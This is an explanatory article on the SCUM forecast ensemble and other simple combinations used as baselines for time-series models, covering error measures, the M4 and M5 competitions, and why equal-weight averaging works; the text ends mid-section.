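# Simple forecast ensembles such as SCUM as baselines for judging time-series models

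## Time-series forecasts, baselines and scores

SCUM (Simple Combination of Univariate Models) forecasts a series of numbers by running four classical statistical models on it and taking the median of their forecasts. A forecast that combines several models, by a mean or a median, is called an ensemble. In *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, Petropoulos and Svetunkov (2020) describe the version they entered in the 2018 M4 forecasting competition, where it came sixth for point forecasts. Researchers who build neural forecasting models have since used SCUM as a baseline, a method they run on the same task as a new model to judge the new model's score. How good a new model looks therefore depends partly on which baseline its makers picked and how they scored the two.

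### Series, horizon and test period

A univariate time series records one quantity at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or a region's hourly electricity load. *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) states the forecasting problem in its usual form, which is to predict the next $H$ values, $y_{T+1},\dots,y_{T+H}$, from the history $y_1,\dots,y_T$, where $H$ is the forecast horizon. A point forecast gives one number for each step, while a probabilistic forecast gives several quantiles. The outcome should fall below the 0.9 quantile, for instance, nine times in ten.

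To score a method without waiting for future data, researchers hold out the last $H$ observations of a known series as a test period. They fit the method on the earlier observations and compare its forecasts with the held-out values. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) did this in *Chronos* on 42 datasets to test a family of neural forecasting models from Amazon, with horizons $H$ from 4 steps (yearly tourism data) to 56 (daily cash withdrawals).

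A test period loses its value if the forecaster tunes a method on it. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, held back a further $H$ observations for tuning while they developed their own M4 entry. They also moved the cut-off through the last twelve observations of yearly series and forecast one year ahead each time. The ranking of the methods could change with the cut-off, so a small difference in accuracy over one test period is weak evidence that one method is better.

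### The classical model families

SCUM draws on four families of forecasting models. Exponential smoothing predicts future values using a weighted average of past values, with weights that shrink exponentially with age. ETS (error, trend, seasonality) adds a trend and a repeating seasonal pattern where needed. The software fits many variants and keeps the one with the best information criterion, a score that balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters.

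Complex exponential smoothing (CES) removes most of those choices. Its equations produce non-linear paths that can move between a flat level and a trend, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the series has a trend.

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) starts by differencing the series, replacing values with the changes between them, until it stays around a constant level. It then predicts each value from recent values and recent forecast errors.

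The Theta method removes seasonality, then splits the remaining series into a straight trend line and a line with double the curvature of the data. It extrapolates both lines and combines them. Castle and colleagues set out how the standard version amounts to simple exponential smoothing plus half the slope of the fitted trend, so the forecast grows more slowly than the past data did. Theta performed best in M3, the competition before M4.

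Two simpler methods need no fitting. Naive repeats the last observed value. Seasonal Naive repeats the value from one season earlier, so its forecast for next January is last January's figure. Seasonal Naive is the best possible forecast when each observation equals the one a season before it plus random noise, according to the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*.

### Local, task-specific and pretrained models

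Ansari and colleagues classify forecasting models by the data used to estimate their parameters. A local model estimates its parameters separately for each series. All the classical families are local, and they can have very little data to fit. The shortest yearly series in M4, for example, had 13 observations.

A task-specific model is a neural network trained on all the series in one dataset and then used to forecast that dataset. A pretrained model, or time-series foundation model, is trained once on many datasets and then forecasts new series without further fitting. The Chronos models were pretrained on data from 28 datasets, with about 890,000 series and 84 billion observations. Zero-shot forecasting means forecasting a dataset that was not used in training. Of the 42 Chronos test datasets, 27 were zero-shot, while the training data included the other 15 except for their test periods.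 When a pretrained model beats a local one, the margin reflects the extra training data as well as the model's design.

### Forecasting competitions

In a forecasting competition, organisers publish the histories of many series, withhold the later values, and score the forecasts that entrants submit. Entrants cannot tune on the withheld values, which is the format's great advantage over a test that researchers run on their own model.

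The M-competitions are named after their founder, Spyros Makridakis. The first three date to 1982, 1993 and 2000 (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020, *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods*). M4 ran from January to May 2018 and used 100,000 series that the organisers drew at random from a database of 900,000. It greatly increased the number of series and methods (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M4 Competition*) and added prediction intervals. M5 used retail data, and M6, which began in February 2022, combined forecasting with investment returns. Makridakis (2025) believes the competitions shifted the field's attention from the mathematical properties of models to which ones forecast well.

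### Four error measures

M4 scored point forecasts with two measures and a blend of them. The first is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error:

$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{200}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}\frac{|y_t-\hat y_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat y_t|}$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the forecast of $y_t$. Despite its name, the measure is asymmetric. If the true value is 100, a forecast of 110 scores 9.5 and a forecast of 90 scores 10.5, because the denominator includes the forecast. Castle and colleagues point out that this rewards forecasting too high.

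The mean absolute scaled error, which Hyndman and Koehler introduced in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), divides by something that the forecast cannot influence:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

Here $m$ is the number of observations in a season (12 for monthly data, 4 for quarterly). The denominator is Seasonal Naive's average error within the history.

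Suppose a shop has two seasons a year and sales of 10, 20, 12, 24, 14 and 26. The differences from the same season a year earlier are 2, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 2.5. A model forecasts 16 and 27 for the next two seasons, and the shop then sells 17 and 30. The errors are 1 and 3, an average of 2, so the MASE is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8.

Seasonal Naive would have forecast 14 and 26, for errors of 3 and 4 and a MASE of 1.4. Its MASE on the test period therefore need not be 1. In the Chronos tests, it was 46.9 on a dataset of daily Covid deaths with a 30-day horizon, because the denominator includes the small early changes and the test period does not. MASE is also undefined for a series that never changes from season to season, because the denominator is zero.

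M4's overall weighted average, the OWA, puts sMAPE and MASE on a common footing by dividing each by the score of Naive2:

$$\text{OWA}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right)$$

Naive2 is Naive with a seasonal adjustment. It removes any seasonal pattern that a statistical test detects, repeats the last adjusted value, and puts the pattern back. OWA measures error relative to Naive2, so Naive2 always scores 1. The winner of M4, a hybrid of a neural network and exponential smoothing, scored 0.821 over the whole competition.

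That overall figure almost entirely reflects performance on yearly, quarterly and monthly data, which made up 95 percent of the series. The table shows the make-up of M4 alongside the OWA of its winner and of its official benchmark, a plain average of three exponential smoothing forecasts. The scores are as reproduced in *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021).

| Data | Series | Horizon | $m$ in MASE | OWA, benchmark | OWA, winner |
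|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 1 | 0.867 | 0.778 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 4 | 0.890 | 0.847 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 12 | 0.920 | 0.836 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 1 | 0.926 | 0.851 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 1 | 0.978 | 1.046 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 24 | 1.556 | 0.440 |

Probabilistic forecasts need a different measure. The weighted quantile loss, WQL, starts from a penalty for a single quantile forecast $q$ at level $\alpha$ when the outcome is $x$:

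$$\text{QL}_\alpha(q,x)=\max\big\{\alpha\,(x-q),\;(1-\alpha)\,(q-x)\big\}$$

For a 0.9 quantile, an outcome 10 units above the forecast costs 9 and an outcome 10 units below it costs only 1. That is the right asymmetry for a value which the outcome should rarely exceed. The WQL doubles these penalties, adds them up over all series $i$ and time steps $t$, divides by the total size of the outcomes, and averages over $K$ quantile levels:

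$$\text{WQL}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{2\sum_{i,t}\text{QL}_{\alpha_k}\big(q^{(\alpha_k)}_{i,t},x_{i,t}\big)}{\sum_{i,t}|x_{i,t}|}$$

Ansari and colleagues use nine quantile levels, from 0.1 to 0.9. The resulting score approximates a weighted average of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard measure for whole forecast distributions. This score depends on scale, so a series with values in the millions outweighs one with values in the tens, whereas MASE gives both equal weight.

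### Averaging over many datasets

In an ordinary average, a MASE of 46.9 on one dataset would dominate a MASE of 0.8 on another, so Ansari and colleagues divide a model's error on each dataset by Seasonal Naive's error on the same dataset. The result is called the relative score, and a value below 1 means the model did better than Seasonal Naive. In the shop example, the relative score is 0.8 / 1.4, or 0.57.

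They then take the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ scores. Suppose a model has half of Seasonal Naive's error on one dataset and twice its error on another, for relative scores of 0.5 and 2. The arithmetic mean is 1.25, which makes the model look 25 percent worse than Seasonal Naive. But if the model is the divisor instead, Seasonal Naive's relative scores are 2 and 0.5, which makes it look 25 percent worse than the model. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. With a geometric mean, the choice of divisor does not change how the models rank.

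The main alternative is to rank the models on each dataset and average each model's ranks. If the 2 in the example were 1.01, the model would lose the second dataset only narrowly, and its geometric mean would fall from 1 to 0.71. Its average rank would stay at 1.5, because it would still have one win and one loss. Hyndman and Koehler left ranks out of their comparison of measures because ranks don't show the size of the errors and depend on how many methods are compared.

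SCUM's standing can depend on whether results are summarized by average rank or relative score. On the MASE scores for the 27 zero-shot datasets in *Chronos*, SCUM came first of 24 models by average rank (8.204) and sixth by relative score (0.838). It was usually near the top but occasionally did much worse, as on hourly electricity load in Texas, where its error was 1.7 times Seasonal Naive's.

Geometric means reduce the effect of such failures but don't remove it. On the air-quality dataset KDD Cup 2018, one of the 15 datasets that Chronos had trained on, SCUM's WQL was 7.631 against 0.556 for Seasonal Naive, a relative score of almost 14. SCUM's overall relative WQL on those 15 datasets is 1.06, slightly worse than Seasonal Naive, but would be about 0.88 without KDD Cup 2018. SCUM's MASE on KDD Cup 2018 was a little better than Seasonal Naive's, so its poor WQL presumably came from the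 outer quantiles rather than the median forecast. The overall score is therefore a misleading guide to SCUM's typical performance, though ranks alone would hide the failure.

### Three jobs for a baseline

A baseline can set the minimum accuracy a model should reach. Naive and Seasonal Naive take almost no computation, so there is no reason to use a model on data where it is less accurate than they are, however good its average elsewhere. M4's winner fell short of this minimum on daily series, where its OWA was 1.046.

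A baseline can also serve as a unit of measurement, as Naive2 does in the OWA and Seasonal Naive does in the relative score. For this purpose, the method needs to give a sensible score on every dataset and the same number when two laboratories run it, but its accuracy hardly matters.

The third use of a baseline is as a serious alternative, the method a competent forecaster would otherwise use. Armstrong's *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2001) puts this comparison at the centre of evaluation, requiring researchers to test a method against reasonable alternatives.

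A method can do one of these jobs well and another badly. M4's official benchmark was a strong rival overall, and Agathangelou and colleagues count only 17 methods that beat it. But on hourly data its OWA of 1.556 was far worse than Naive2's, so an entrant could beat the benchmark there and still fall short of Naive2, the minimum. SCUM would make a poor unit. In the Chronos tests it has no score on four of the 15 datasets used in training, where Ansari and colleagues enter a relative score of 1 for any model that failed or ran out of time. Its WQL on KDD Cup 2018 is also so high that dividing by it would make almost any model look very good. Seasonal Naive is a good unit but often a weak rival. A model with a relative MASE of 0.90 on the 27 zero-shot datasets has beaten Seasonal Naive by 10 percent but is still well behind SCUM, which scores 0.838.

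## How SCUM works and why a median of four forecasts does well

SCUM fits ETS, CES, ARIMA and dynamic optimised Theta (DOTM) to each series and takes the median of their forecasts at each step of the horizon. Petropoulos and Svetunkov built it from existing R packages with their default settings. Forecasting a monthly series took a few seconds on a laptop. The user supplies only the history, the horizon and the length of a season.

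### Automatic selection within each model

Each of the four methods is a family of models, and the software chooses one member for each series. For ETS, it chooses using the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc). Petropoulos and Svetunkov used one package for seasons of up to 24 observations and another for weekly and hourly data. The second package offers 30 ETS variants, but it uses a search shortcut and fits at most ten of them.

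CES involves a smaller choice. The software compares one non-seasonal and two seasonal versions, again by AICc.

For ARIMA, the software first uses a statistical test to choose how many times to difference the series. It then fits four simple models and keeps the one with the lowest AICc. Next, it raises or lowers the number of past values and past errors in the equation by one, moves to any neighbouring model with a lower AICc, and stops when no neighbour is better. It allows at most five of each, or two of each for the seasonal terms. This search is fast, but it can miss the model with the lowest AICc overall.

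DOTM first tests for seasonality. If the test finds a seasonal pattern, the software divides it out of the series and puts it back at the end. The standard Theta method always doubles the curvature of the data in its second line, whereas DOTM estimates the best multiplier for each series. For series longer than 5,000 observations, Petropoulos and Svetunkov gave DOTM only the last 5,000, which affected three daily series in M4.

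SCUM fits all four models by minimising the squared error one step ahead, whereas M4 scored forecasts with sMAPE and MASE over horizons of up to 48 steps. Petropoulos and Svetunkov consider this mismatch a weakness and suggest fitting the models to the competition's own measure.

### From four forecasts to one

The median of an even number of values is the mean of the middle two. If the models forecast 100, 104, 110 and 180 for next month, SCUM drops the 100 and the 180 and averages the other two to get 107. The mean of all four is 123.5. If the highest forecast were 1,800 instead of 180, the mean would rise to 528.5 and the median would stay at 107.

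SCUM takes the median separately at each forecast step, so the middle two models can change along the horizon. It might average ETS and ARIMA for next month, but CES and DOTM for a year ahead. The combined path would then differ from every individual model's forecasts.

SCUM builds its prediction intervals the same way, taking the median of the four upper bounds and the median of the four lower bounds. One model with an extremely wide interval therefore does little harm, but two can, and SCUM's intervals did become unstable on one air-quality dataset.

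Because SCUM takes the median of the models' interval bounds, its interval doesn't widen when the models disagree. Suppose two models forecast 100 and two forecast 120, all with a standard deviation of 10. The median bounds give an interval centred on 110 that is exactly as wide as each model's own. Pooling the four distributions into one would give a wider interval. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, gives the variance of such a pool as the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the forecasts around their mean. Here that is 100 + 100 = 200, for a standard deviation of about 14.

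The last step replaces any negative number with zero. This could only help on M4, which contained no negative values, but it would be a mistake on data that can be negative, such as temperatures or profits.

### SCUM against its own members in M4

SCUM also came sixth in M4 for prediction intervals. For point forecasts, it came second on weekly series and third on quarterly series. Agathangelou and colleagues report that its OWA was 5.6 percent better than the official benchmark's, compared with 8.6 percent for the winner, 6.7 percent for the runner-up and 4.2 percent for the seventh-place entry.

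Petropoulos and Svetunkov then scored each of the four models alone on the same series. The table shows how much larger each model's error was than SCUM's, in percent, with sMAPE before the slash and MASE after it. A negative figure means SCUM did worse.

| Data | ETS | CES | ARIMA | DOTM | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 12.3 / 11.4 | 10.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 10.2 | 0.1 / −0.2 | 0.9 / −0.1 |
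| Quarterly | 5.1 / 3.8 | 8.0 / 7.2 | 6.5 / 4.2 | 3.0 / 6.1 | 0.7 / 0.2 |
| Monthly | 5.2 / 3.8 | 6.7 / 5.7 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 3.6 / 7.2 | −0.3 / −0.3 |
| Weekly | 5.5 / 7.6 | 21.4 / 13.9 | 0.7 / 5.8 | 14.6 / 15.5 | 1.5 / 1.2 |
| Daily | 4.5 / 8.4 | 2.1 / 0.4 | 7.1 / 5.8 | 2.2 / 1.3 | 0.8 / 1.8 |
| Hourly | 10.5 / 15.4 | 124.2 / 72.8 | 4.3 / −3.9 | 6.2 / 22.8 | 16.0 / 5.7 |
| Overall | 7.1 / 7.7 | 8.5 / 9.6 | 6.7 / 6.5 | 2.6 / 3.3 | 0.3 / 0.0 |

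Individual models beat SCUM in only two cases, both on MASE. DOTM was very slightly better on yearly series, and ARIMA was better on hourly series. DOTM was clearly the strongest member overall. Entered alone, it would have scored roughly 3 percent better than the official benchmark, enough for about tenth place.

The best single model depends on the data's frequency. By sMAPE, it is DOTM for yearly, quarterly and monthly data, ARIMA for weekly and hourly data, and CES for daily data. Dropping CES because of its overall score would have removed the best daily model, and relying on DOTM would have produced poor forecasts for weekly series.

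Petropoulos and Svetunkov also counted how often each model supplied one of the two middle values. If the four models were interchangeable, each would do so half the time. ETS did so more than half the time on every kind of data, from 56.3 percent of quarterly forecasts to 64.7 percent of hourly ones. CES did so less than half the time on every kind. On the 138,000 yearly forecasts its share was only 27.5 percent, so it was usually the highest or the lowest of the four.

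However, a model that is in the middle more often isn't necessarily more accurate. On yearly data, ETS and ARIMA were in the middle more often than DOTM (59.1 and 58.0 percent against 55.5), but their errors were more than 10 percent larger. Forecasts that agree are more likely to fall in the middle, and the two weaker models tended to agree with each other on yearly data.

### How much the median contributes

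SCUM's high place in M4 had very little to do with using the median rather than the mean. The last column of the table compares SCUM with the mean of the same four forecasts. Overall, the mean's sMAPE was 0.3 percent higher and its MASE was the same. That would have raised the OWA by about 0.15 percent, and the mean would still have finished sixth. On monthly series, the largest group, the mean was slightly better than SCUM.

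Hourly data are the exception. CES failed badly on them, with an sMAPE more than double SCUM's. This raised the sMAPE for the mean of the four forecasts to 16 percent above SCUM's, making the mean less accurate than ETS, ARIMA or DOTM alone. M4 had so few hourly series that the failure barely affects the overall figure, but it could decide the result of a test made up mostly of hourly data.

The wider literature doesn't settle whether the mean or the median works better either. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews comparisons that favour the mean, others that favour the median, and one that found no significant difference. The results probably depend on how often a model in the pool makes a very large error.

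When none of the four forecasts is wildly wrong, the median is only slightly less accurate than the mean. For four equally accurate models with normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.8 between any two of them, the error variance of the mean is 85 percent of a single model's, and that of the median is about 86 percent. This small loss is worth accepting for protection against one wild forecast when software forecasts thousands of series without anyone looking at them.

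SCUM's median is also a trimmed mean, since it drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the other two. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020), in *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, started with the nine models behind M4's best combination, removed the inaccurate ones and those with highly correlated errors, and took a trimmed mean of the rest. This trimmed mean did almost as well as the original combination, which used estimated weights, and was less likely to produce a very bad forecast.

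### Why averaging reduces error

The error of an average forecast is the average of the individual errors. If one model is 10 too high and another is 6 too low, their mean is 2 too high. Even when both are too high, the mean is no further off than the worse forecast.

The size of the gain depends on how closely the errors move together. Suppose $n$ unbiased forecasts all have error variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of their mean is the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$:

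$$\text{Var}(\text{mean})=\frac{n s^2+n(n-1)\,r s^2}{n^2}=s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

For four models with $r=0.8$, this is $s^2(0.8+0.05)=0.85\,s^2$. The typical error is proportional to the square root, so a single model's error is 8.5 percent larger than the error of the four-model mean. The 0.8 is an assumption, since Petropoulos and Svetunkov didn't publish the correlations between their four models, but the result is close to the gaps they found in M4.

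The formula splits the error into a shared part, $r s^2$, which averaging does not reduce, and an individual part, which shrinks as $n$ grows. With independent errors ($r=0$), averaging four models would halve the typical error. With $r=0.8$, the variance stays above $0.8\,s^2$ however many models are averaged, and four models achieve three quarters of the possible reduction. Doubling the pool to eight lowers the variance only from $0.85\,s^2$ to $0.825\,s^2$, whereas four models with a correlation of 0.6 would lower it to $0.7\,s^2$.

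Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, gives a general version for models that are not equally accurate. The error variance of the mean forecast is $1/n$ times the models' average error variance plus $(n-1)/n$ times the average covariance between their errors. With four models, the average covariance gets three quarters of the weight, so a mediocre model can still improve the pool if its errors are different enough. For example, if three models have errors with variance 1 and correlations of 0.8, their mean has an error variance of 0.867. Adding a fourth model with variance 1.2 lowers this to 0.768 if its correlation with the others is 0.5, but raises it to 0.891 if the correlation is 0.8.

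Petropoulos and Svetunkov make the same case for their choice of models by describing what each one does. ETS breaks a series into components, ARIMA uses the dependence between neighbouring values, CES follows non-linear long-term movements, and DOTM combines a long-term trend with short-term curvature.

There is an old objection to combining forecasts in this way. All four models use the same data, the history of one series, so if one of them described that history correctly, the others would add nothing. Wallis recounts Clive Granger's point that when two forecasts use the same information, a combination can beat both only if both are suboptimal. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) describes how statisticians used this argument against an early study of combinations in 1974. They said that if adding another forecast to an ARIMA model helped, the ARIMA model was wrong and the researcher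 should have fixed it.

The objection is logically sound but doesn't help someone with 13 yearly observations, who has no way to find the correct model. Suppose sales have grown steadily for ten years. An ETS model with a trend may extend the full slope, while the Theta method extends about half of it. One forecast will probably be too high and the other too low, but nobody can tell from the history which is which. Hendry and Clements (2002) doubt that opposite biases explain much, because they see no reason to build a systematically biased model. But automatic software can produce such pairs without anyone intending it.

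### Why equal weights are hard to beat

SCUM ignores how accurate each model has been. It looks wasteful to count CES as much as DOTM, and Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, showed how to do better in theory. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers with weights based on past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either. For two unbiased forecasts with error standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the best weight on the first is

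$$w=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

and the second gets $1-w$. With these weights the combination is never worse than the better forecast. Equal weights offer no such guarantee.

In practice, however, equal weights are hard to beat. Clemen's review of more than 200 publications found that simple averages often did as well as complex schemes, a result economists later named the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues report that the puzzle has persisted through decades of further studies, including one of growth and unemployment forecasts in which few weighting schemes beat the simple average.

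Most explanations start from the fact that forecasters don't know $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\rho$ and have to estimate them from past errors. Suppose the true standard deviations are 10 and 11 and the correlation is 0.8. The best weight on the first forecast is then 0.73, which gives an error variance of 96.8. Equal weights give 99.3, so knowing the true values would reduce the error variance by about 2.5 percent.

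If the past errors wrongly suggest that the second forecast is better, the formula gives it a weight of 0.73 and the variance rises to 106.6. The loss is about three times the possible gain. With 20 normally distributed past errors, the sample would rank the two forecasts wrongly about a quarter of the time.

An error in the estimated correlation can also distort the weights. If the estimate of $\rho$ were 0.95 instead of 0.8, the formula would give the first forecast a weight of 1.38 and the second a weight of −0.38. Clemen and Winkler (1986) warn that such estimates are especially unstable when forecasts are highly correlated, as economic forecasts often are. One remedy is to ignore the correlations and weight each forecast by the inverse of its past mean squared error. Clemen cites two large comparisons in which this worked better than using estimated correlations.

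Elliott (2011) points out that estimation error can explain the puzzle only if optimal weights offer little gain over equal weights. Elliott derives bounds on that gain and conditions under which it is exactly zero. Four equally accurate models with equal correlations meet those conditions because their optimal weights are all one quarter, and models that are nearly alike come close to meeting them.

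Equal weights also have an advantage when the models' relative accuracy changes over time. A model that did best before a recession may do worst after it, and weights fitted to the earlier period will then be wrong however well the forecaster estimated them.

The explanation is not fully settled. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 analysis by Zischke and others, which found that in large samples the variability in a combined forecast's performance comes from fitting the underlying models, and estimating the weights adds none. But that result concerns long histories, and many M4 series were short.

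M4 also showed that learned weights can beat a simple combination. Its runner-up combined nine models and beat SCUM by about one percentage point of OWA. A machine-learning model predicted the weights from 42 features of each series, such as the strength of its trend. It learned from patterns across many thousands of series, whereas older schemes used only the past errors of one series, which makes equal weights hard to beat.

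### Better than the best model, or only safer?

Instead of combining forecasts, a forecaster could pick the best model for each series. *To combine or not to combine* (Hibon and Evgeniou, 2005) compared the two approaches on the 3,003 series of the M3 competition. With hindsight, the best individual forecasts were as good as the best combinations.

But a forecaster can't know in advance which method will be most accurate. Hibon and Evgeniou therefore used a simple criterion to choose an individual method or a combination without looking at the test period. The selected combinations were significantly more accurate than the selected individual methods, and their accuracy varied less. They concluded that the advantage of combining is lower risk. A combination of several methods rarely does as badly as a poorly chosen single method.

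Another simple ensemble came third on M4's yearly series. In *Fast and accurate yearly time series forecasting with forecast combinations*, Shaub (2020) similarly concluded that it was accurate more because it avoided poor forecasts than because it beat the best individual models.

SCUM beat all four of its members in ten of the 12 comparisons in the table above (six kinds of data and two measures). Its margin over the best member was often small, such as 0.1 percent on yearly sMAPE and 0.4 percent on daily MASE. But the best member differed from one kind of data to the next, and using SCUM didn't require knowing which it was. These results are averages over many series, so one of the four may well have been closer on any single series.

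Käso's formula gives a condition for an average to beat its best member. If four forecasts have an average correlation of 0.8 and no negative correlations, the variance of their mean is at most 85 percent of the worst member's variance. The mean is therefore certain to beat the best member if the best member's variance is above that level, which means that the best member's typical error is within about 8 percent of the worst member's. SCUM's four members were that close in M4 overall, but not on hourly data, where CES was far behind and the plain mean was less accurate than ARIMA.

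Käso checked the theory on all 100,000 M4 series by averaging the 5, 10 or 15 best of 25 forecasts for each. When the correlation was low enough to meet the condition, the average beat its best member almost every time. When the correlation was well above that level, the average usually lost; averages of five forecasts on monthly and quarterly data won only about 2 percent of the time. The test is hard on the average because Käso picked the best member using the same few test observations, and which forecast looks best over six or eight steps is partly luck. The results still show that beating the best member depends on the members having similar accuracy and different errors.

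### Where the method fails

The median protects against one bad model, but not against two of the four going wrong in the same direction. If the forecasts are 100, 104, 170 and 180, and the two high ones are wrong, the median is 137, which is little better than the mean of 138.5.

All four forecasts can also be wrong together, because each extends the same history. If a factory closes or a tax changes just after the last observation, every forecast will miss it. M4 had many such cases. Agathangelou and colleagues listed the series with the largest errors for each of the top ten entries, which ranged from Theta-based methods to a neural hybrid. On quarterly data, the same three series headed all ten lists in the same order. The large errors occurred mainly because later values didn't follow the earlier pattern.

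When the break lies within the history, Petropoulos and Svetunkov suggest fitting the models only to data from after the change, if enough remains to estimate the parameters. The SCUM entry used the full history, which for the longest monthly series meant using 2,794 observations, or more than 230 years of data, to forecast 18 months.

SCUM allows only one season length per series, but some series have several seasonal cycles. Hourly electricity use, for example, has daily, weekly and yearly patterns. For hourly data, Petropoulos and Svetunkov chose a season length of 168 hours, or one week. A weekly cycle contains the daily one, so the models could also capture differences between Monday and Sunday mornings. But M4's hourly series had only 700 to 960 observations, which is four to six examples of each hour of the week.

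For daily data, SCUM used a seven-day season and did not model the yearly cycle, so the approach of Christmas or summer could appear only as a drift in the level. This mattered little over M4's 14-day horizon but would matter much more over three months. Petropoulos and Svetunkov propose a method that separates several cycles before forecasting, and they expect it to help most at longer horizons.

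Intermittent demand, where most observations are zero, breaks the assumptions of all four models. Suppose a shop sells five units of a spare part on one day in ten, at random. Average demand is 0.5 units a day, but a smoothing model raises its forecast after each sale and lowers it until the next. These changes don't make the forecast better, because the timing of one sale doesn't help predict the next. Seasonal adjustment by division also works badly when many values are zero. Combining the four forecasts doesn't remove an error they share.

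The usual scores add to this problem. In this example, a constant forecast of 0.5 has an average absolute error of 0.9, while a forecast of zero has an error of 0.5. The zero forecast therefore gets a better MASE, even though it would leave the shelf empty. Croston's method, the classical alternative for such data, estimates the size of a sale and the time between sales separately.

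## How combined forecasts became standard baselines

Simple combinations had a good record long before SCUM. In the M1 competition of 1982, combinations were more accurate on average than the individual methods in them, and a plain average did better than a more complex weighted one, according to the summary in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022). Combinations again did better on average in M3, in 2000. The organisers of M4 then made a combination the official benchmark for every entry.

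### Comb, the benchmark of M4

The Comb benchmark is the mean of three exponential smoothing forecasts. Simple exponential smoothing estimates the current level of a series and forecasts that level for every future step. Holt's method adds a trend and extends it in a straight line. Damped exponential smoothing also adds a trend but shrinks it at each step, so the forecast gradually flattens.

Suppose all three methods estimate the current level at 100, the two with a trend estimate growth of 6 a month, and the damped method keeps 80 percent of the growth from one month to the next. For next month they forecast 100, 106 and 104.8, so Comb forecasts 103.6. For a year ahead they forecast 100, 172 and about 122, so Comb forecasts about 131, which is still growth but far less than Holt's method forecasts.

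The median would be a poor way to combine these three methods. In the example, the damped forecast always lies between the other two, so the median would always equal the damped forecast. SCUM's members come from four different families, and their forecasts have no fixed order.

Comb had already won M2, the 1993 competition, when M4 began, according to *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (Cawood and van Zyl, 2022).

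Comb was hard to beat. Only 17 of about 50 entries did so, and 12 of those were themselves combinations, mostly of statistical methods. The winner beat Comb by 9.4 percent on sMAPE, which Makridakis and colleagues round to "close to 10%", and by 8.6 percent on OWA. The top sixteen entries beat it by an average of 4.5 percent on sMAPE.

The choice of Comb also affected what people concluded from M4 about machine learning. None of the six entries that used machine learning alone beat Comb, and only one beat Naive2. The organisers took this as support for their earlier paper, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*.

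The result is weaker evidence about neural networks in general than it seems. The review *Forecasting* (2020) points out that the machine-learning methods that did badly against averages of exponential smoothing models treated each series separately. The two best entries in M4 also used machine learning but learned from many series at once.

### The benchmarks of M5

The M5 competition ran on the data-science platform Kaggle from March to June 2020. Entrants forecast the daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores, 28 days ahead. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, describe 24 benchmarks: 16 statistical methods, four machine-learning methods and four combinations. They chose methods that were popular, available, easy to use and needed little computation.

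The sales data form a hierarchy, which gives a forecaster two ways to work. The bottom-up way is to forecast each product in each store and add up the results. The top-down way is to forecast total sales and divide them according to each product's recent share. The four combinations were all means of two forecasts:

| Benchmark | Forecasts averaged |
|---|---|
| Com_b | Bottom-up ETS and bottom-up ARIMA |
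| Com_t | Top-down ETS and top-down ARIMA |
| Com_tb | Top-down ETS and bottom-up ETS |
| Com_lg | A neural network fitted to each series and one fitted across all series |

The organisers chose a single method, bottom-up ETS (ES_bu), as the main benchmark rather than any of the four combinations. They describe it as the most accurate of the 24 benchmarks and easy to run in most forecasting software. All four combinations were therefore less accurate, including Com_b, the average of ES_bu and ARIMA, so adding ARIMA made the ETS forecast worse on these data. Many of the series consisted largely of zeros, which neither model handles well.

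Of the 5,507 teams, 48.4 percent beat Naive, 35.8 percent beat Seasonal Naive, and 7.5 percent (415 teams) beat ES_bu. The margin over ES_bu exceeded 10 percent for 106 teams and 20 percent for five.

In M4, by contrast, about a third of the entries beat Comb, and the winner's margin was under 10 percent. These differences don't show which baseline was stronger. A smaller share of teams beat ES_bu in M5, but Kaggle attracted thousands of teams, and more than half of them could not beat even Naive. Margins at the top were larger in M5, but the teams could use prices, promotions and holidays, which ES_bu ignored, and M5 scored forecasts by squared error with more weight on products that brought in more money.

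The number of teams that beat ES_bu also depended on the rule that each team select one submission for the final ranking. Under that rule, 415 teams beat ES_bu. If the organisers had instead counted each team's best submission in hindsight, 672 teams would have beaten it.

### An announced benchmark and an adopted entrant

Comb and SCUM became baselines in opposite ways. M4's organisers named Comb as a benchmark before the entries arrived, so entrants knew what they had to beat, and the organisers could not switch to a weaker or stronger benchmark after seeing the scores.

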